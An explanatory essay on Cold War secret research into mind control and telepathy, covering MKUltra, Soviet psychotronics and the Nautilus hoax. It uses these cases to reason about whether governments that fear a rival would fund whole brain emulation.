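# Secret State Research on Mind Control and Psychic Powers, and What It Predicts for Brain Emulation

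## What is the question, and which cases bear on it?

Whole brain emulation would copy a particular human brain into software that behaves as the original would. If a government feared that a rival was close to doing this, how likely would it be to start its own secret programme? Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, so there is no earlier emulation race to study. The nearest evidence comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union secretly funded research on mind control, telepathy and remote viewing (the claimed ability to describe a distant or hidden target without using the senses). Officials on each side often believed that the other was ahead.

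The question takes the fear as given. How easily it might arise and whether it would be correct are separate matters.

### Scan, reconstruct, simulate

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) defines brain emulation, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) still uses that definition. To scan a brain, technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice finely enough to show the connections between individual nerve cells. The experts Sandberg and Bostrom consulted mostly settled on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Scanning destroys the brain, so it takes place after death.

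Reconstruction turns the images into a model. Software traces each cell from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions where one cell signals to another), identifies cell types and estimates quantities such as the strength of each connection. Simulation means running this model on a computer, attached to a simulated or robotic body that supplies sensations and carries out movements. Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work a little differently, adding recordings from living brains because a wiring diagram alone leaves many of the model's parameters undetermined. Researchers have so far mapped whole brains of adult fruit flies, but they are a long way from mapping a human brain.

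Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that engineers could do all this without knowing how a brain produces thought. They would need an inventory of the parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. This requires a level of detail below which finer events make no difference to behaviour. Nobody yet knows whether the brain has such a level, and if it doesn't, emulation in this sense is impossible.

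"Emulation" is also a stricter term than "simulation". In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, a brain's state x(t) changes by a rule f as inputs I arrive, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the brain produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own state X(t), rule F and output function G simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, for the same inputs from a matching start. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f once the two sets of states are matched one to one. No copy would track its original exactly, since brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so Sandberg and Bostrom require only that the copy's behaviour stay within the range expected of the original under the same noise.

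Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

A government might want to be the first to emulate a human brain because an emulation is data, which its owner could copy. Sandberg and Bostrom's definition also allows the copy to run at a different speed from the original. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, starts from the expectation that such copies would be cheap and could replace human labour in almost every economic niche. A thousand copies of one good weapons engineer, each running at ten times human speed, would do ten thousand engineer-years of thinking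 in a year. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows what speed the hardware would allow, but a rival could not close a lead of that kind by hiring more engineers.

### The Cold War cases

Emulation is one of several speculative mind technologies, meaning proposed ways to read, control, extend or copy minds that have not been proven feasible when a state funds them. Officials in 1953 did not know whether a drug could make a prisoner tell the truth. That uncertainty makes their case comparable to emulation, regardless of what was learned later.

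Three Cold War programmes fit the description. In MKUltra, which ran from 1953 to 1964, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) paid for research on drugs, hypnosis and other possible means of controlling behaviour. Soviet psychotronics was research on telepathy and on devices that supposedly acted on minds or bodies at a distance. *Unconventional research in USSR and Russia* (2013) cites a 1975 report on the subject by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, so American analysts were following it. Stargate was the last code name of the American remote-viewing programme and is used here for the whole programme. According to a memoir by Puthoff, who ran the early research, the highly classified work lasted more than two decades, first at the Stanford Research Institute and then at the contractor Science Applications International Corporation.

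All three were covert programmes, meaning state-funded work whose existence, sponsor or purpose the state hides from the public. Testimony in the U.S. Senate's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977) describes how the CIA hid its funding behind intermediaries known as cut-outs. Senator Edward Kennedy told the same hearing that 86 universities or institutions had taken part, and that the agency had often funded leading researchers without their knowledge. A government worried about emulation could therefore fund brain research through ordinary-looking grants, without a secret laboratory, and perhaps not even the scientists would know they were part of a covert programme.

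Secrecy also leaves historians with fewer records. CIA director Richard Helms ordered the destruction of the main MKUltra files in 1973. Ten years earlier, the agency's inspector general had noted that staff kept no records of how they planned and approved tests.

Much of this spending wasriven by a perceived gap, the belief that a rival is ahead in some capability. The National Security Archive (2026), a research institute that collects declassified documents, writes of a perceived "mind control gap" in the early Cold War, when the CIA believed it had fallen behind the Soviet Union and China in interrogation techniques. Such a belief can lead a government to spend whether or not the rival has the capability, so the count of cases has to record what the government believed separately from what the rival had.

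The phrase echoes the missile gap, the supposed Soviet lead in ballistic missiles that alarmed American politicians in the late 1950s and turned out not to exist. The missile gap did not involve mind research, but it shows how a false belief about a rival influences a state's decisions, and it is much better documented than the mind programmes. A few years earlier, an equally false "bomber gap" had helped push the US Air Force into a build-up that peaked at more than 2,500 bombers.

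The comparison is limited because everyone involved already knew that missiles and bombers worked. Officials who overestimated the Soviet arsenal risked buying too many useful weapons, while those who overestimated Soviet telepathy risked paying for something that could not exist. The missile gap is therefore good evidence of how strongly fear influences governments, but rather weak evidence of how readily they will fund an unproven idea.

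### From cases to a rate

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred among comparable past cases. Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) quotes an example from *Superforecasting*, a book about prediction. Suppose you know a good deal about the Renzetti family and want to guess whether they own a pet. A skilled forecaster starts with the share of American households that own one, about 62 per cent, and then considers the family's details. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls the starting figure the outside view and the details the inside view.

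A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster chooses as comparable. Metaculus' *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* points out that people often use "base rate" and "reference class" interchangeably. It is better to keep them separate, because the forecaster chooses the class and then gets the base rate by counting within it. The Renzettis, for example, might belong at once to the classes of American households, households with young children, and households whose landlord forbids animals, and each class would give a different starting figure.

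Choosing a reference class is much harder for brain emulation. A forecaster could count only secret state research on minds, which keeps the cases similar but leaves very few of them. Counting every occasion on which a state believed a rival was ahead in some technology would give a larger sample, but it would include the missile gap, with the weakness just described. No statistical rule determines which class is right, so the forecaster has to argue that the chosen cases are similar enough to brain emulation.

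A list of famous secret programmes contains only governments that acted, so its rate of pursuit is 100 per cent by construction. A usable reference class must also include cases where officials had a similar fear and did nothing, but those cases tend to leave few documents.

### Three different outcomes

Even with the right cases in hand, "pursue" is too loose a word to count with. It covers at least three outcomes:

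- An exploratory programme is a small effort meant to find out whether something works.
- A crash programme is a large, urgent effort to build a capability, with money and staff to match.
- A working capability is something the state can actually use, with results it can rely on.

Crash programmes are usually compared with the Manhattan Project, which produced the atomic bomb, and the Apollo programme, which put Americans on the moon. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compares both with American energy research after the oil crises of the 1970s. Live Science's *Obama's Energy Plan Faces Tough Road, History Suggests* reports its figures in 2008 dollars. The Manhattan Project received about $4.4 billion a year and Apollo $7 billion, and each took 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product in its peak year.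 Energy research received slightly under $3.4 billion a year after the initial shock but achieved less, so large sums do not guarantee a working capability.

Staff may be the tighter constraint for emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly towards it, and probably no more than 5,000 even counting neighbouring fields. An exploratory programme could hire a handful of them. A crash programme on anything like the scale of the Manhattan Project would have to train most of its people first or hire them away from other work.

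Stargate counts as a "yes" for one outcome and a "no" for the other two. The US government paid to find out whether remote viewing worked, so the exploratory programme is a clear yes. It kept paying for over twenty years, but one main contractor at a time and some in-house work do not amount to a crash programme. Nor did the government obtain a working capability. Mumford, Rose and Goslin (1995) reviewed the research and its applications in *An Evaluation of Remote Viewing*. The CIA then accepted that laboratory trials had shown a statistically significant effect, but found no case in which the results had guided an intelligence operation. Critics have attacked the review's methods and conclusions, but an effect that intelligence officers cannot use still counts here as a no.

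MKUltra is harder to classify. The financial records that CIA staff found in 1977 cover 149 subprojects, many of them tiny. Six consisted of library searches and attendance at seminars and conferences, and three that supported an Army unit at Fort Detrick cost a total of about $11,000 between 1953 and 1960. On that evidence, MKUltra looks more like many inexpensive investigations under one name than a single large effort like the Manhattan Project. The small budgets did not make the research harmless, since another six subprojects tested drugs on people who did not know they were subjects.

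One would want to define a working emulation in advance, because partial results will come first and somebody will announce them as success. Sandberg and Bostrom rank possible criteria for success. A complete scan of a brain is low in their ranking, and they do not count it as emulation. The higher levels are, in ascending order, a model that shows the normal range of human behaviour and learning, one that keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills, and one that can fill a human job. A government that wanted cheap expert labour would need something close to the model that can fill a job. A fruit-fly model, or even a sleeping human cortex in software, would be a major scientific achievement but would give the government none of the advantage it feared losing.

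The three outcomes can have very different probabilities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nine in ten governments with this fear pay for a cheap preliminary study, one in ten of those goes on to a crash programme, and one crash programme in five succeeds. The chance that a fearful government "pursues" the technology is then 90 per cent, 9 per cent or 1.8 per cent, depending on which outcome the word refers to. The last figure assumes that a state can get a working emulation only through a crash programme. It would be too low if a state could instead wait for researchers working openly to do most of the neuroscience, then take over their results at a late stage.

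## What did the CIA do when it believed its enemies could control minds?

The CIA's fear of mind control began with confessions that seemed to make no sense. In 1949 Cardinal József Mindszenty, the head of the Catholic Church in Hungary, confessed at his trial to plotting against the communist state, and many people in the West thought he looked drugged. During the Korean War (1950–53) captured American airmen signed statements saying they had dropped germ weapons. Many Americans could not believe that ordinary pressure had produced these confessions, and they suspected a secret technique, which journalists called brainwashing.

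Reports about drugs strengthened the suspicion. The 1977 U.S. Senate hearing record reprints a chapter by the Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. The committee traced the Navy's early CHATTER programme to 1947, when officials heard that the Soviets were getting "amazing results" from truth drugs. The CIA later received reports that the Soviet Union had tried to buy the world's supply of LSD, a newly discovered hallucinogen. One CIA officer told the committee that he and his colleagues had been "literally terrified".

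He said this more than twenty years later, when CIA staff had good reason to present their work as self-defence. A memo from January 1952 is better evidence. In it, the chief of the CIA's medical staff claimed that interrogation reports contained "ample evidence" of communists using drugs, electric shock and possibly hypnosis on their enemies. He found it hard not to become "rabid about our apparent laxity". So at least some officials were afraid at the time.

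The CIA had little evidence that its enemies could control minds, and some of its officers knew it. According to meeting notes described by the National Security Archive (2024), American, British and Canadian intelligence officers met in 1951 to discuss how to control minds, and agreed that neither reports on the Soviet Union nor Western research gave conclusive evidence of a breakthrough. They still wanted more research because they thought even small gains in knowledge would justify the effort. One of the foreign officers was at first more interested in why people adopt political beliefs, but after long discussion he too became enthusiastic about controlling individuals.

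A government that reasons like this will start its own research if its rival might be ahead, provided that the stakes look high and the research looks cheap.

### From BLUEBIRD to MKUltra

On 20 April 1950 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, authorised $65,515 for the agency's first programme, BLUEBIRD. The plan called for interrogation teams, each with a psychiatrist, a hypnotist and a polygraph (lie detector) operator. Under cover of a routine polygraph test, a team would use drugs and hypnosis to find out whether a defector or agent was genuine. Between trips abroad, the psychiatrists would experiment with these techniques and teach CIA staff to resist them.

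Hillenkoetter approved this two months before the Korean War began, so the prisoners' confessions cannot have started the research, although they may well have helped it grow.

In August 1951 the CIA renamed the project ARTICHOKE. Responsibility for it moved back and forth between offices, and one early director, Robert Williams, reported that his staff had not carried out their planned field tests. They had no confidence in their existing techniques, had found no better ones, and few doctors would join them. But later in 1952 the CIA's security office described two interrogations of suspected Russian double agents as "entirely successful". Office heads then agreed that ARTICHOKE should look for "means of control" in general, a wider aim than better interrogation.

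MKUltra followed on 13 April 1953, when Allen Dulles, the new CIA director, approved a proposal from Richard Helms, then a senior official in the branch that ran covert operations. It was mainly a way of paying for research. Helms wanted to spend six per cent of the agency's technical staff's research budget without ordinary contracts, because contracts would reveal the government's interest and scientists feared that signing them would damage their reputations. Sidney Gottlieb, who headed the technical staff's chemical division, ran the programme.

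ARTICHOKE continued alongside MKULTRA for some years. Its interrogators drugged people under the pretence of medical treatment, which Gottlieb found too restrictive. In secret testimony to the Church Committee's staff in 1975, he said he had wanted a more covert technique that would work on a person who did not think he was seeing a doctor (discussed in National Security Archive, 2026).

### Grants, fronts and money

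Gottlieb's staff first paid specialists at universities, hospitals and drug companies to look for promising substances. Doctors then tried these on people in hospitals and prisons. At a federal prison for drug addicts in Lexington, Kentucky, inmates who volunteered for experiments with hallucinogens received the drug they were addicted to as a reward. Finally, the CIA tested substances on people who did not know they had taken anything.

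The money often went through foundations that hid its origin. Harold Wolff, a neurologist at Cornell, ran one of them, the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology. John Gittinger, a CIA psychologist who helped with the society, told the U.S. Senate hearing that it operated like any other foundation and let its researchers publish what they liked. He guessed that it had spent about $150,000 a year.

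Another front, the Geschickter Fund, helped the CIA acquire a laboratory at Georgetown University Hospital. The agency passed $375,000 through an intermediary towards a new wing. Since this looked like a private gift, the federal government matched it with public money. In return, the CIA expected to get the use of a sixth of the wing, professional cover for three of its biochemists, and patients and volunteers for experiments.

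The surviving papers name 185 researchers from outside the government and 80 institutions, slightly fewer than the 86 that Senator Kennedy mentioned. The 80 institutions included 44 colleges and universities, 12 hospitals or clinics not attached to universities, and 3 prisons. Of the 149 subprojects, 56 dealt with the effects of drugs or alcohol and 8 with hypnosis. Another 23 covered topics such as motivation, training and defectors. Four examined how magicians' tricks might help an agent slip somebody a drug, and one analyzed extrasensory perception.

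Nobody at the hearing gave a total cost. The Church Committee wrote only that the CIA had spent "millions of dollars" on materials and ways of delivering them. Even tens of millions over a decade would not have made MKUltra a crash programme.

### An interrogation, a drink and a hospital ward

According to its own account, the CIA used an ARTICHOKE interrogation in early 1954 to find out whether one of its important agents was genuine and whether to believe his past reports. The agent had influenza, or believed he did. A team took him to a safehouse and, while pretending to treat him, gave him massive doses of drugs and hypnotised him. They kept him in this condition for about twelve hours and questioned him directly for ninety minutes.

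Consultants who reviewed the case thought the team had taken chances with the doses but that the results apparently justified the risk. Their opinion is weak evidence that the technique worked. Testing whether a drug makes people truthful requires facts to check the answers against and, ideally, a similar person questioned without the drug. As far as anyone knows, the consultants had neither. They were judging whether the man's answers sounded convincing, and a drugged man can sound convincing while saying what he thinks his questioners want to hear.

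The LSD tests in CIA safehouses were even less scientific. In June 1952, Gottlieb recruited George White, a federal narcotics agent. Using the name Morgan Hall, White ran apartments for the tests in New York and San Francisco. He or an associate might pick up a stranger in a bar, invite him back and put a drug in his food or drink. CIA staff could watch through a one-way mirror and record what happened. They did not examine the subjects beforehand, and no doctor was present.

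The technical staff justified this by arguing that people who know they have taken a drug may react differently from those who don't, and the CIA meant to use these drugs on people who would not know. But the tests still required proper observation, and White's people were not trained to observe subjects and seldom saw anyone after the first few hours. Several subjects were ill for hours or days, and at least one went to hospital. The CIA's inspector general looked into the tests in 1963 and said at most that they might help staff to practise delivering a drug and to recognise the visible signs that it was taking effect.

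The number of tests is uncertain. Gottlieb later estimated about forty, using plastic ampoules that each held roughly 80 micrograms of LSD. Kennedy thought the number could have been considerable, because the safehouses had operated for eight or nine years and spent a lot of cash. The number can't be determined from the accounts because Gottlieb had excused White from providing receipts.

By then one experiment had ended in a death. In November 1953 Gottlieb and his deputy, Robert Lashbrook, secretly put LSD in a bottle of liqueur at a retreat for CIA and Army scientists. One of the guests, Frank Olson, became depressed and paranoid, and nine days later he fell from a tenth-floor hotel window in New York. Members of his family have questioned the official finding of suicide. The head of the technical staff locked up the CIA's LSD, and Dulles sent Gottlieb a critical letter, though Gottlieb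 was told it was not a reprimand. Yet other CIA papers show that by February 1954 tests on unwitting people had resumed or had never stopped.

The most extreme work took place in Montreal at the Allan Memorial Institute, a psychiatric hospital attached to McGill University. Its director, Ewen Cameron, received CIA money through Wolff's society. His subjects were patients who had come to him for treatment. He believed he could break down their disturbed patterns of thought and replace them with healthier ones. In the first stage, "depatterning", he kept patients asleep with drugs and gave them repeated electroshocks. In the second, "psychic driving", he played them recorded messages over and over, in some cases for weeks or months. In 1983, lawyers for a former patient, Velma Orlikow, questioned Gottlieb about the CIA's dealings with Cameron. According to the National Security Archive, Gottlieb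 evaded most of their questions and repeatedly said he could not remember key events.

Cameron came closer than anyone else in MKUltra to attempting brainwashing as the public imagined it. Many of his patients lost large parts of their memory, but nobody has shown that the recordings put anything useful in its place, which suggests that a mind is much easier to damage than to rewrite.

### No secret science

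Meanwhile the CIA had set out to learn what the communists were really doing. Dulles gave the job to Wolff, who worked with a Cornell colleague, Lawrence Hinkle. They drew on interviews with former prisoners and with people who had served in communist police forces, and published a version of their report in 1956.

Hinkle and Wolff found that Soviet and Chinese interrogators isolated their prisoners, kept them cold, tired and hungry, and questioned them for weeks until signing a confession seemed like the only way out. Police had used most of these methods long before the communists took power. Hinkle and Wolff found no good evidence that interrogators relied on drugs or hypnosis, or that psychiatrists had designed the system.

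Gittinger also testified that the experience of prisoners in China had more or less convinced him and his colleagues that the interrogators' techniques, not drugs, produced the confessions. By 1961 or 1962 he considered it proven that brainwashing by an exotic drug or device did not exist. He complained that *The Manchurian Candidate*, a 1962 film about a brainwashed assassin, had set the CIA back a long time by making something impossible look plausible.

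The methods could still be harsh and effective. At the same U.S. Senate hearing, Senator Malcolm Wallop suggested that foreign powers had fairly advanced ways of changing prisoners' behaviour, and Stansfield Turner, the CIA director in 1977, agreed. This is compatible with what Hinkle and Wolff found, because a captor who controls a prisoner's sleep, food and company for months can do a great deal to him without new technology. The CIA had been wrong about the cause, and therefore wrong to think that laboratory research could help it catch up with its enemies.

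### Why did the research continue?

If the CIA had wanted only to protect its own people, the 1956 report should have led it to end most of the drug work, or at least reduce it. Turner accepted in 1977 that the project continued for some time after the agency learned that foreign powers did not have the drug it feared. Wolff, who had helped show that the communists had no secret method, went on to work with the CIA on a combination of drugs and sensory deprivation that might erase a person's mind.

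One explanation is that the CIA had wanted an offensive weapon all along. The BLUEBIRD plan of April 1950 already provided for teams that would use drugs and hypnosis on other people in support of covert operations, although the Church Committee described a defensive programme whose purpose soon changed. When Helms proposed MKUltra three years later, he put the ability to use such materials first and treated defence as an added benefit, since the research would also show what an enemy might be able to do.

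After Dulles questioned the cost of the Georgetown laboratory, the technical staff drew up a wish list. One item was a substance that would help people endure torture and attempts at brainwashing. Others were meant to cause amnesia, paralysis, confusion or illogical thinking, or to alter someone's personality. In April 1953 officials had even discussed using ARTICHOKE methods on American prisoners returning from Korea, whose treatment had caused so much alarm. They concluded that publicity and poor handling had probably made this impossible.

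Fear was still a motive. It is hard to imagine the CIA's leaders approving such risky and probably illegal work if they had felt safe, and the medical chief's 1952 memo is hard to read as a pretext. The medical chief also cited the alleged communist methods as a reason for the CIA to develop its own more aggressively. Fear and ambition were therefore compatible motives. If an enemy could control minds, then mind control was possible, and anyone who believed that would want the technique for himself.

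This helps to explain why Hinkle and Wolff's work had so little effect. They had shown that the communists had no drug for controlling people, but not that such a drug was impossible, so an ambitious officer could conclude that the United States might develop one first. LSD must have encouraged this hope, since it plainly had dramatic effects on the mind, even if nobody could direct them.

The CIA also told so few people about MKUltra that hardly anyone could ask why the work continued after its original justification had gone. Only two people in the technical division fully understood the programme, according to the inspector general's 1963 report. An earlier inspection, in 1957, had missed the safehouse tests, and the agency's chief lawyer did not hear of them until the 1970s.

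The CIA also competed with the U.S. Army, which was testing LSD too and tried to hide its overseas tests from the CIA. In a 1964 memo, written while he was asking for permission to restart the safehouse tests, Helms warned that without realistic testing the CIA would lose its ability to restrain the Defense Department from running its own operations. He also raised the foreign threat again, citing signs of Soviet "aggressiveness" in the use of covert chemicals. Because he was seeking permission, the memo is better evidence of which arguments he expected to succeed than of what the Soviet Union was doing.

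Fear seems to have been the main reason the work was approved between 1950 and 1953, while ambition and secrecy did more to keep it going afterwards. If so, correcting a false belief about a rival may do a lot to prevent a programme but little to stop one that already exists.

### The end of the programme

The tests on unwitting Americans stopped because John Vance, who worked for the CIA's inspector general, learned of the safehouses by chance during a wider inspection in the spring of 1963. The inspector general, John Earman, then wrote a report recommending that the CIA end the tests on American citizens. He was mostly worried that the agency would be damaged if the public found out, and he was willing to let it keep testing drugs on foreigners.

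Earman wrote that, as of 1960, there was no effective knockout pill, truth serum, aphrodisiac or "recruitment pill", although he thought the CIA had made real progress in using drugs to support interrogation. Drugging people during an interrogation is far short of controlling them, but CIA officers had certainly used the drugs. By 1957 the technical staff had six ready for operations and had given them to 33 people. Frank Laubinger, a CIA official, told senators in 1977 that he knew of no drug from the programme that had reached operational use, but he was relying mainly on financial papers, and the 1957 inspectors were much closer to events.

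Gottlieb and Helms both argued for continuing the tests. Helms reasoned that the test subjects had to be unwitting because the eventual targets would be. He admitted that "we have no answer to the moral issue". John McCone, then the CIA director, neither approved resuming the tests nor formally cancelled them, so the temporary freeze became permanent.

MKUltra shrank after that. Turner dated its end to 1964, but the Church Committee heard that the CIA had cut the budget year by year until the late 1960s. Related work continued under other names, including MKSEARCH.

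Gottlieb eventually changed his mind. John Marks, a former State Department official who wrote the first full history of the programme in 1979, quotes a 1972 memo in which Gottlieb recommended closing what was left of it. Gottlieb wrote that the drugs and techniques affected individuals too unpredictably to be useful in operations. His verdict deserves more weight than an outsider's because he had spent some twenty years on this research and had fought to save part of it in 1963. In his 1983 deposition, he dismissed as fiction the idea that the programme had set out to create a "Manchurian Candidate". That denial deserves less weight because he was by then a witness in a lawsuit brought by one of Cameron's patients.

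Helms, by then the director, had the files destroyed in January 1973, shortly before he and Gottlieb left the agency. He later said that the programme was over and that he had wanted to spare the outsiders who had helped the CIA from questions and embarrassment. At least one of Gottlieb's assistants objected that the agency could not reconstruct research it had spent millions on. Anna Paulina Luna, the congresswoman who chaired a 2026 hearing on MKUltra, said in her opening statement that four people spent a whole day tearing up and burning 152 files, and that the head of the CIA's records centre protested in writing (Task Force on the Declassification of Federal Secrets, *Luna Opens Hearing on MKULTRA Project Transparency*).

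The financial papers survived because a budget office had sent them to the records centre separately in 1970. They show whom the CIA paid and when, but seldom what the researchers found. A count of secret programmes relies on surviving records, so it will tend to miss programmes whose managers destroyed their files more thoroughly.

### What the 2024 archive and the 2026 hearing added

The collection the National Security Archive published in December 2024 contains more than 1,200 documents. Most come from the files that Marks obtained in the 1970s, and he had already used some of the most important, including the notes of the 1951 meeting. Other sources include White's appointment diary, Gottlieb's deposition and papers on the Georgetown laboratory kept by a biographer of Dulles. These add detail about how the CIA recruited people and hid its money. They do not overturn the Senate's 1977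 account, but researchers can now check much of it against the original documents.

The hearing on 30 June 2026 added less. *MKULTRA Hearing on Capitol Hill Spotlights CIA 'Crimes Against Humanity'* (JFK Facts, 2026) lists the three witnesses as Stephen Kinzer, a biographer of Gottlieb; Tom O'Neill, a journalist; and Elizabeth Ginexi, formerly of the National Institutes of Health. None of them had worked on MKUltra. *MKUltra hearing turns into intense grilling of NIH researcher* (Grinstein, 2026) reports that Republican members spent much of their effort questioning Ginexi about the origins of COVID-19. The day before, the National Security Archive had predicted that the hearing would reveal little and suggested that Congress would do more good by having the remaining redactions lifted.

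*CIA declassifying newly discovered MKUltra documents* (Cathell, 2026) reports that Luna said the CIA had found more papers on the programme and was working to release them. If these are research files, they may show what Gottlieb's staff learned from subprojects that historians know only from vouchers and receipts.

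## Why did the Soviet Union fund telepathy and psychotronics?

Fear of the Americans can explain only part of the Soviet research, because scientists in state institutes were running telepathy experiments in the 1920s, two decades before the CIA existed. The work stopped before the Second World War, resumed in the 1950s and was still going on when the Soviet Union collapsed.

The broadest overview in English is *Unconventional research in USSR and Russia* by Serge Kernbach, who works at a research centre in Stuttgart. He divides the history into three periods: 1917 to 1937, 1955 to 1980, and 1980 to 2003. Many records are still secret, so he fills the gaps with interviews, popular books and websites. He also accepts much of what he surveys, including a "high-penetrating" radiation from living and non-living things that mainstream physics does not recognise. His dates and names are useful,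 especially where other sources confirm them, but his reports of successful experiments are only claims.

Kernbach treats nearly all this work as government programmes, on the grounds that the Soviet Union had no privately funded science. In *Paranormal Phenomena*, a RAND Corporation briefing for the Pentagon's research agency, Van Dyke and Juncosa (1973) had the impression that the state paid for a few important projects, while most of the other researchers they could identify worked in their spare time and borrowed laboratory equipment after hours. If they were right, Kernbach's survey overstates how often the state decided to pay.

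### Mental radio

Vladimir Bekhterev, who founded the Brain Institute in Leningrad, wanted to know whether one mind could influence another directly. Psi Encyclopedia's *Psi Research in Russia*, a sympathetic account, describes his experiments with Pikki, a fox terrier belonging to the circus trainer Vladimir Durov. On stage, Durov signaled his dogs with an ultrasonic whistle. Bekhterev tested Pikki without it and concluded that the dog was obeying unspoken orders. But dogs can follow small movements of a person's eyes and head, so removing the whistle did not rule out other ordinary signals.

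Leonid Vasiliev, a physiologist and Bekhterev's pupil, took over the research when Bekhterev died in 1927. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Leonid Vasiliev*, he visited institutes in Germany and Paris the following year and met French scientists with the same interests. The field was international, and foreign researchers willingly showed him their work.

The leading hypothesis was that brains send and receive radio waves. Radio was still new, and the Italian psychiatrist Ferdinando Cazzamalli claimed to have detected such waves coming from people's heads. The idea also suited a materialist state because it explained telepathy without spirits. Researchers tested it by putting people in metal chambers that block radio waves, and telepathy seemed to work as well inside as outside. Vasiliev took this to mean that some unknown carrier could pass through metal. But the chamber would also make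 no difference if telepathy didn't exist and the apparent successes came from chance, unnoticed cues or generous scoring.

Kernbach, following several earlier authors, writes that the defence commissar ran a programme on telepathy from 1932 to 1937. Vasiliev's group in Leningrad tried to transmit images and influence people at a distance, while a biophysics laboratory in Moscow looked for the physical carrier of the effect. Neither group knew about the other. In one Moscow experiment, S. Y. Turlygin had a hypnotist act on a person through a pipe and timed how long the person took to fall over. People took longer to fall when a lead screen was in the way. Turlygin concluded that the human body gives off radiation with a wavelength of about two millimetres. Kernbach calls this work extremely important, but he does not ask whether the hypnotist or the subject knew when the screen was there.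 If either did, suggestion could explain the result.

The secret police had their own expert, Alexander Barchenko. They paid for his expedition to Crimea and reportedly fitted out a "black room" where he helped test healers and hypnotists.

None of these sponsors is known to have acted because a rival was ahead. Foreign claims such as Cazzamalli's encouraged the scientists, and the defence commissar presumably hoped for military uses. But nobody has produced a Soviet equivalent of the 1952 memo in which the CIA's medical chief worried about American laxity, though the closed files may contain one. On present evidence, the Soviet state funded telepathy research in the 1930s without believing it had fallen behind, so it might have done so again in the 1960s even without reports of American telepathists.

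Kernbach dates the end of the first period to 1937, at the height of Stalin's purges. The authorities shot Barchenko and his patron in the secret police, Gleb Bokii. Van Dyke and Juncosa date the end of the period to 1939. Kuchinov writes in *Quesalid's Knots*, an essay on Soviet esoteric research, that the war halted the work. None of these writers suggests that officials stopped the funding because the experiments had failed.

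### The Nautilus story

In December 1959 the French magazine *Constellation* published an article by Jacques Bergier about thought transmission as a weapon of war. Two months later Gerald Messadié told the story in more detail in *Science et Vie*, a popular science magazine. He wrote that the US Navy had tested telepathy aboard the nuclear submarine Nautilus in the summer of 1958. On sixteen days in a row, a student called "Smith" concentrated on cards bearing one of five simple symbols, and a lieutenant aboard the submarine, called "Jones", tried to name them. Jones was right 70 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 20 per cent expected from guessing.

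The invented story was plausible because it was set on a submarine. Seawater absorbs most radio waves, so every navy with submarines had trouble sending them messages. Even a Soviet admiral who didn't believe in telepathy could see why the Americans might have tried it.

According to Kernbach, who cites a popular history, the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, received documents in 1960 about American military attempts to use telepathy. That same year, Vasiliev got a telepathy laboratory at Leningrad University. He made good use of the Nautilus story in a 1962 book, writing that the Americans had confirmed what his own group had found 25 years earlier, though over a greater distance and through more obstacles. This flattered Soviet science while implying that it was losing its lead. Ebon, in *Psychic Studies*, sums up the message of Soviet parapsychologists (researchers into alleged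 powers such as telepathy) as "Look what these Americans are doing!"

Ebon, a former administrator of the American Parapsychology Foundation, visited Messadié in Paris about twenty years after the article appeared. Messadié freely admitted that, as a young and overenthusiastic writer, he had fallen for a hoax. He had been given the material by Bergier, who was born in Odessa and claimed to have worked with intelligence services. Ebon never found out why Bergier had passed on the story.

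The US government had always denied the story, and in 1963 an American magazine exposed it as a fabrication. The Soviet press printed excerpts from the exposé, but Van Dyke and Juncosa found that Soviet researchers were still asking American visitors about the Nautilus in the early 1970s. They advised officials in Washington who cared how much the Soviet Union spent on psychic research to remember this episode before sponsoring their own. The false story seemed to have brought Soviet scientists money, so a real American programme might do the same, and the United States was starting one at about that time.

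### Did the hoax start the programme?

Soviet telepathy research had begun to revive before the French articles appeared, although Van Dyke and Juncosa call those articles the stimulus. Turlygin and a colleague, D. G. Mirza, began new telepathy experiments in 1952, and Kernbach dates the opening of their Moscow laboratory to 1955. Vasiliev's booklet *Mysterious Phenomena of the Human Psyche*, which included a chapter on whether "mental radio" exists, came out in 1959, shortly before the first French article. The US Air Force later translated it. Van Dyke and Juncosa themselves place the revival in the late 1950s, which leaves hardly any time for articles published in December 1959 and February 1960 to have caused it.

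Soviet politics had also changed. Ebon points out that parapsychology came into the open under Nikita Khrushchev, whose government was less repressive than Stalin's. Marxists had traditionally grouped telepathy with religion, and a 1956 encyclopedia still called telepathy "anti-social and impossible". Vasiliev argued that finding a physical cause for it would deprive religious believers of one of their mysteries. He was well connected, and with this argument he might have got his laboratory without help from the French press.

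The Moscow laboratory provides some evidence that the hoax made a difference. When Turlygin died in 1958, Mirza took over, and the question of whether to continue the work apparently reached the Academy of Sciences, which made no specific decision. In 1961 the Academy's president, Mstislav Keldysh, discussed the laboratory with a group of eminent scientists, including the physicist Igor Tamm, and they supported it. The Nautilus story had appeared in the meantime, but so had Vasiliev's booklet, and Kernbach does not report what arguments persuaded the meeting. Minutes of that discussion, or the papers sent to Malinovsky, might show whether the hoax played a part.

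The hoax probably helped Soviet scientists get money and permission for research they already wanted to do. They would have asked anyway, but a story about American success made it easier for officials to agree.

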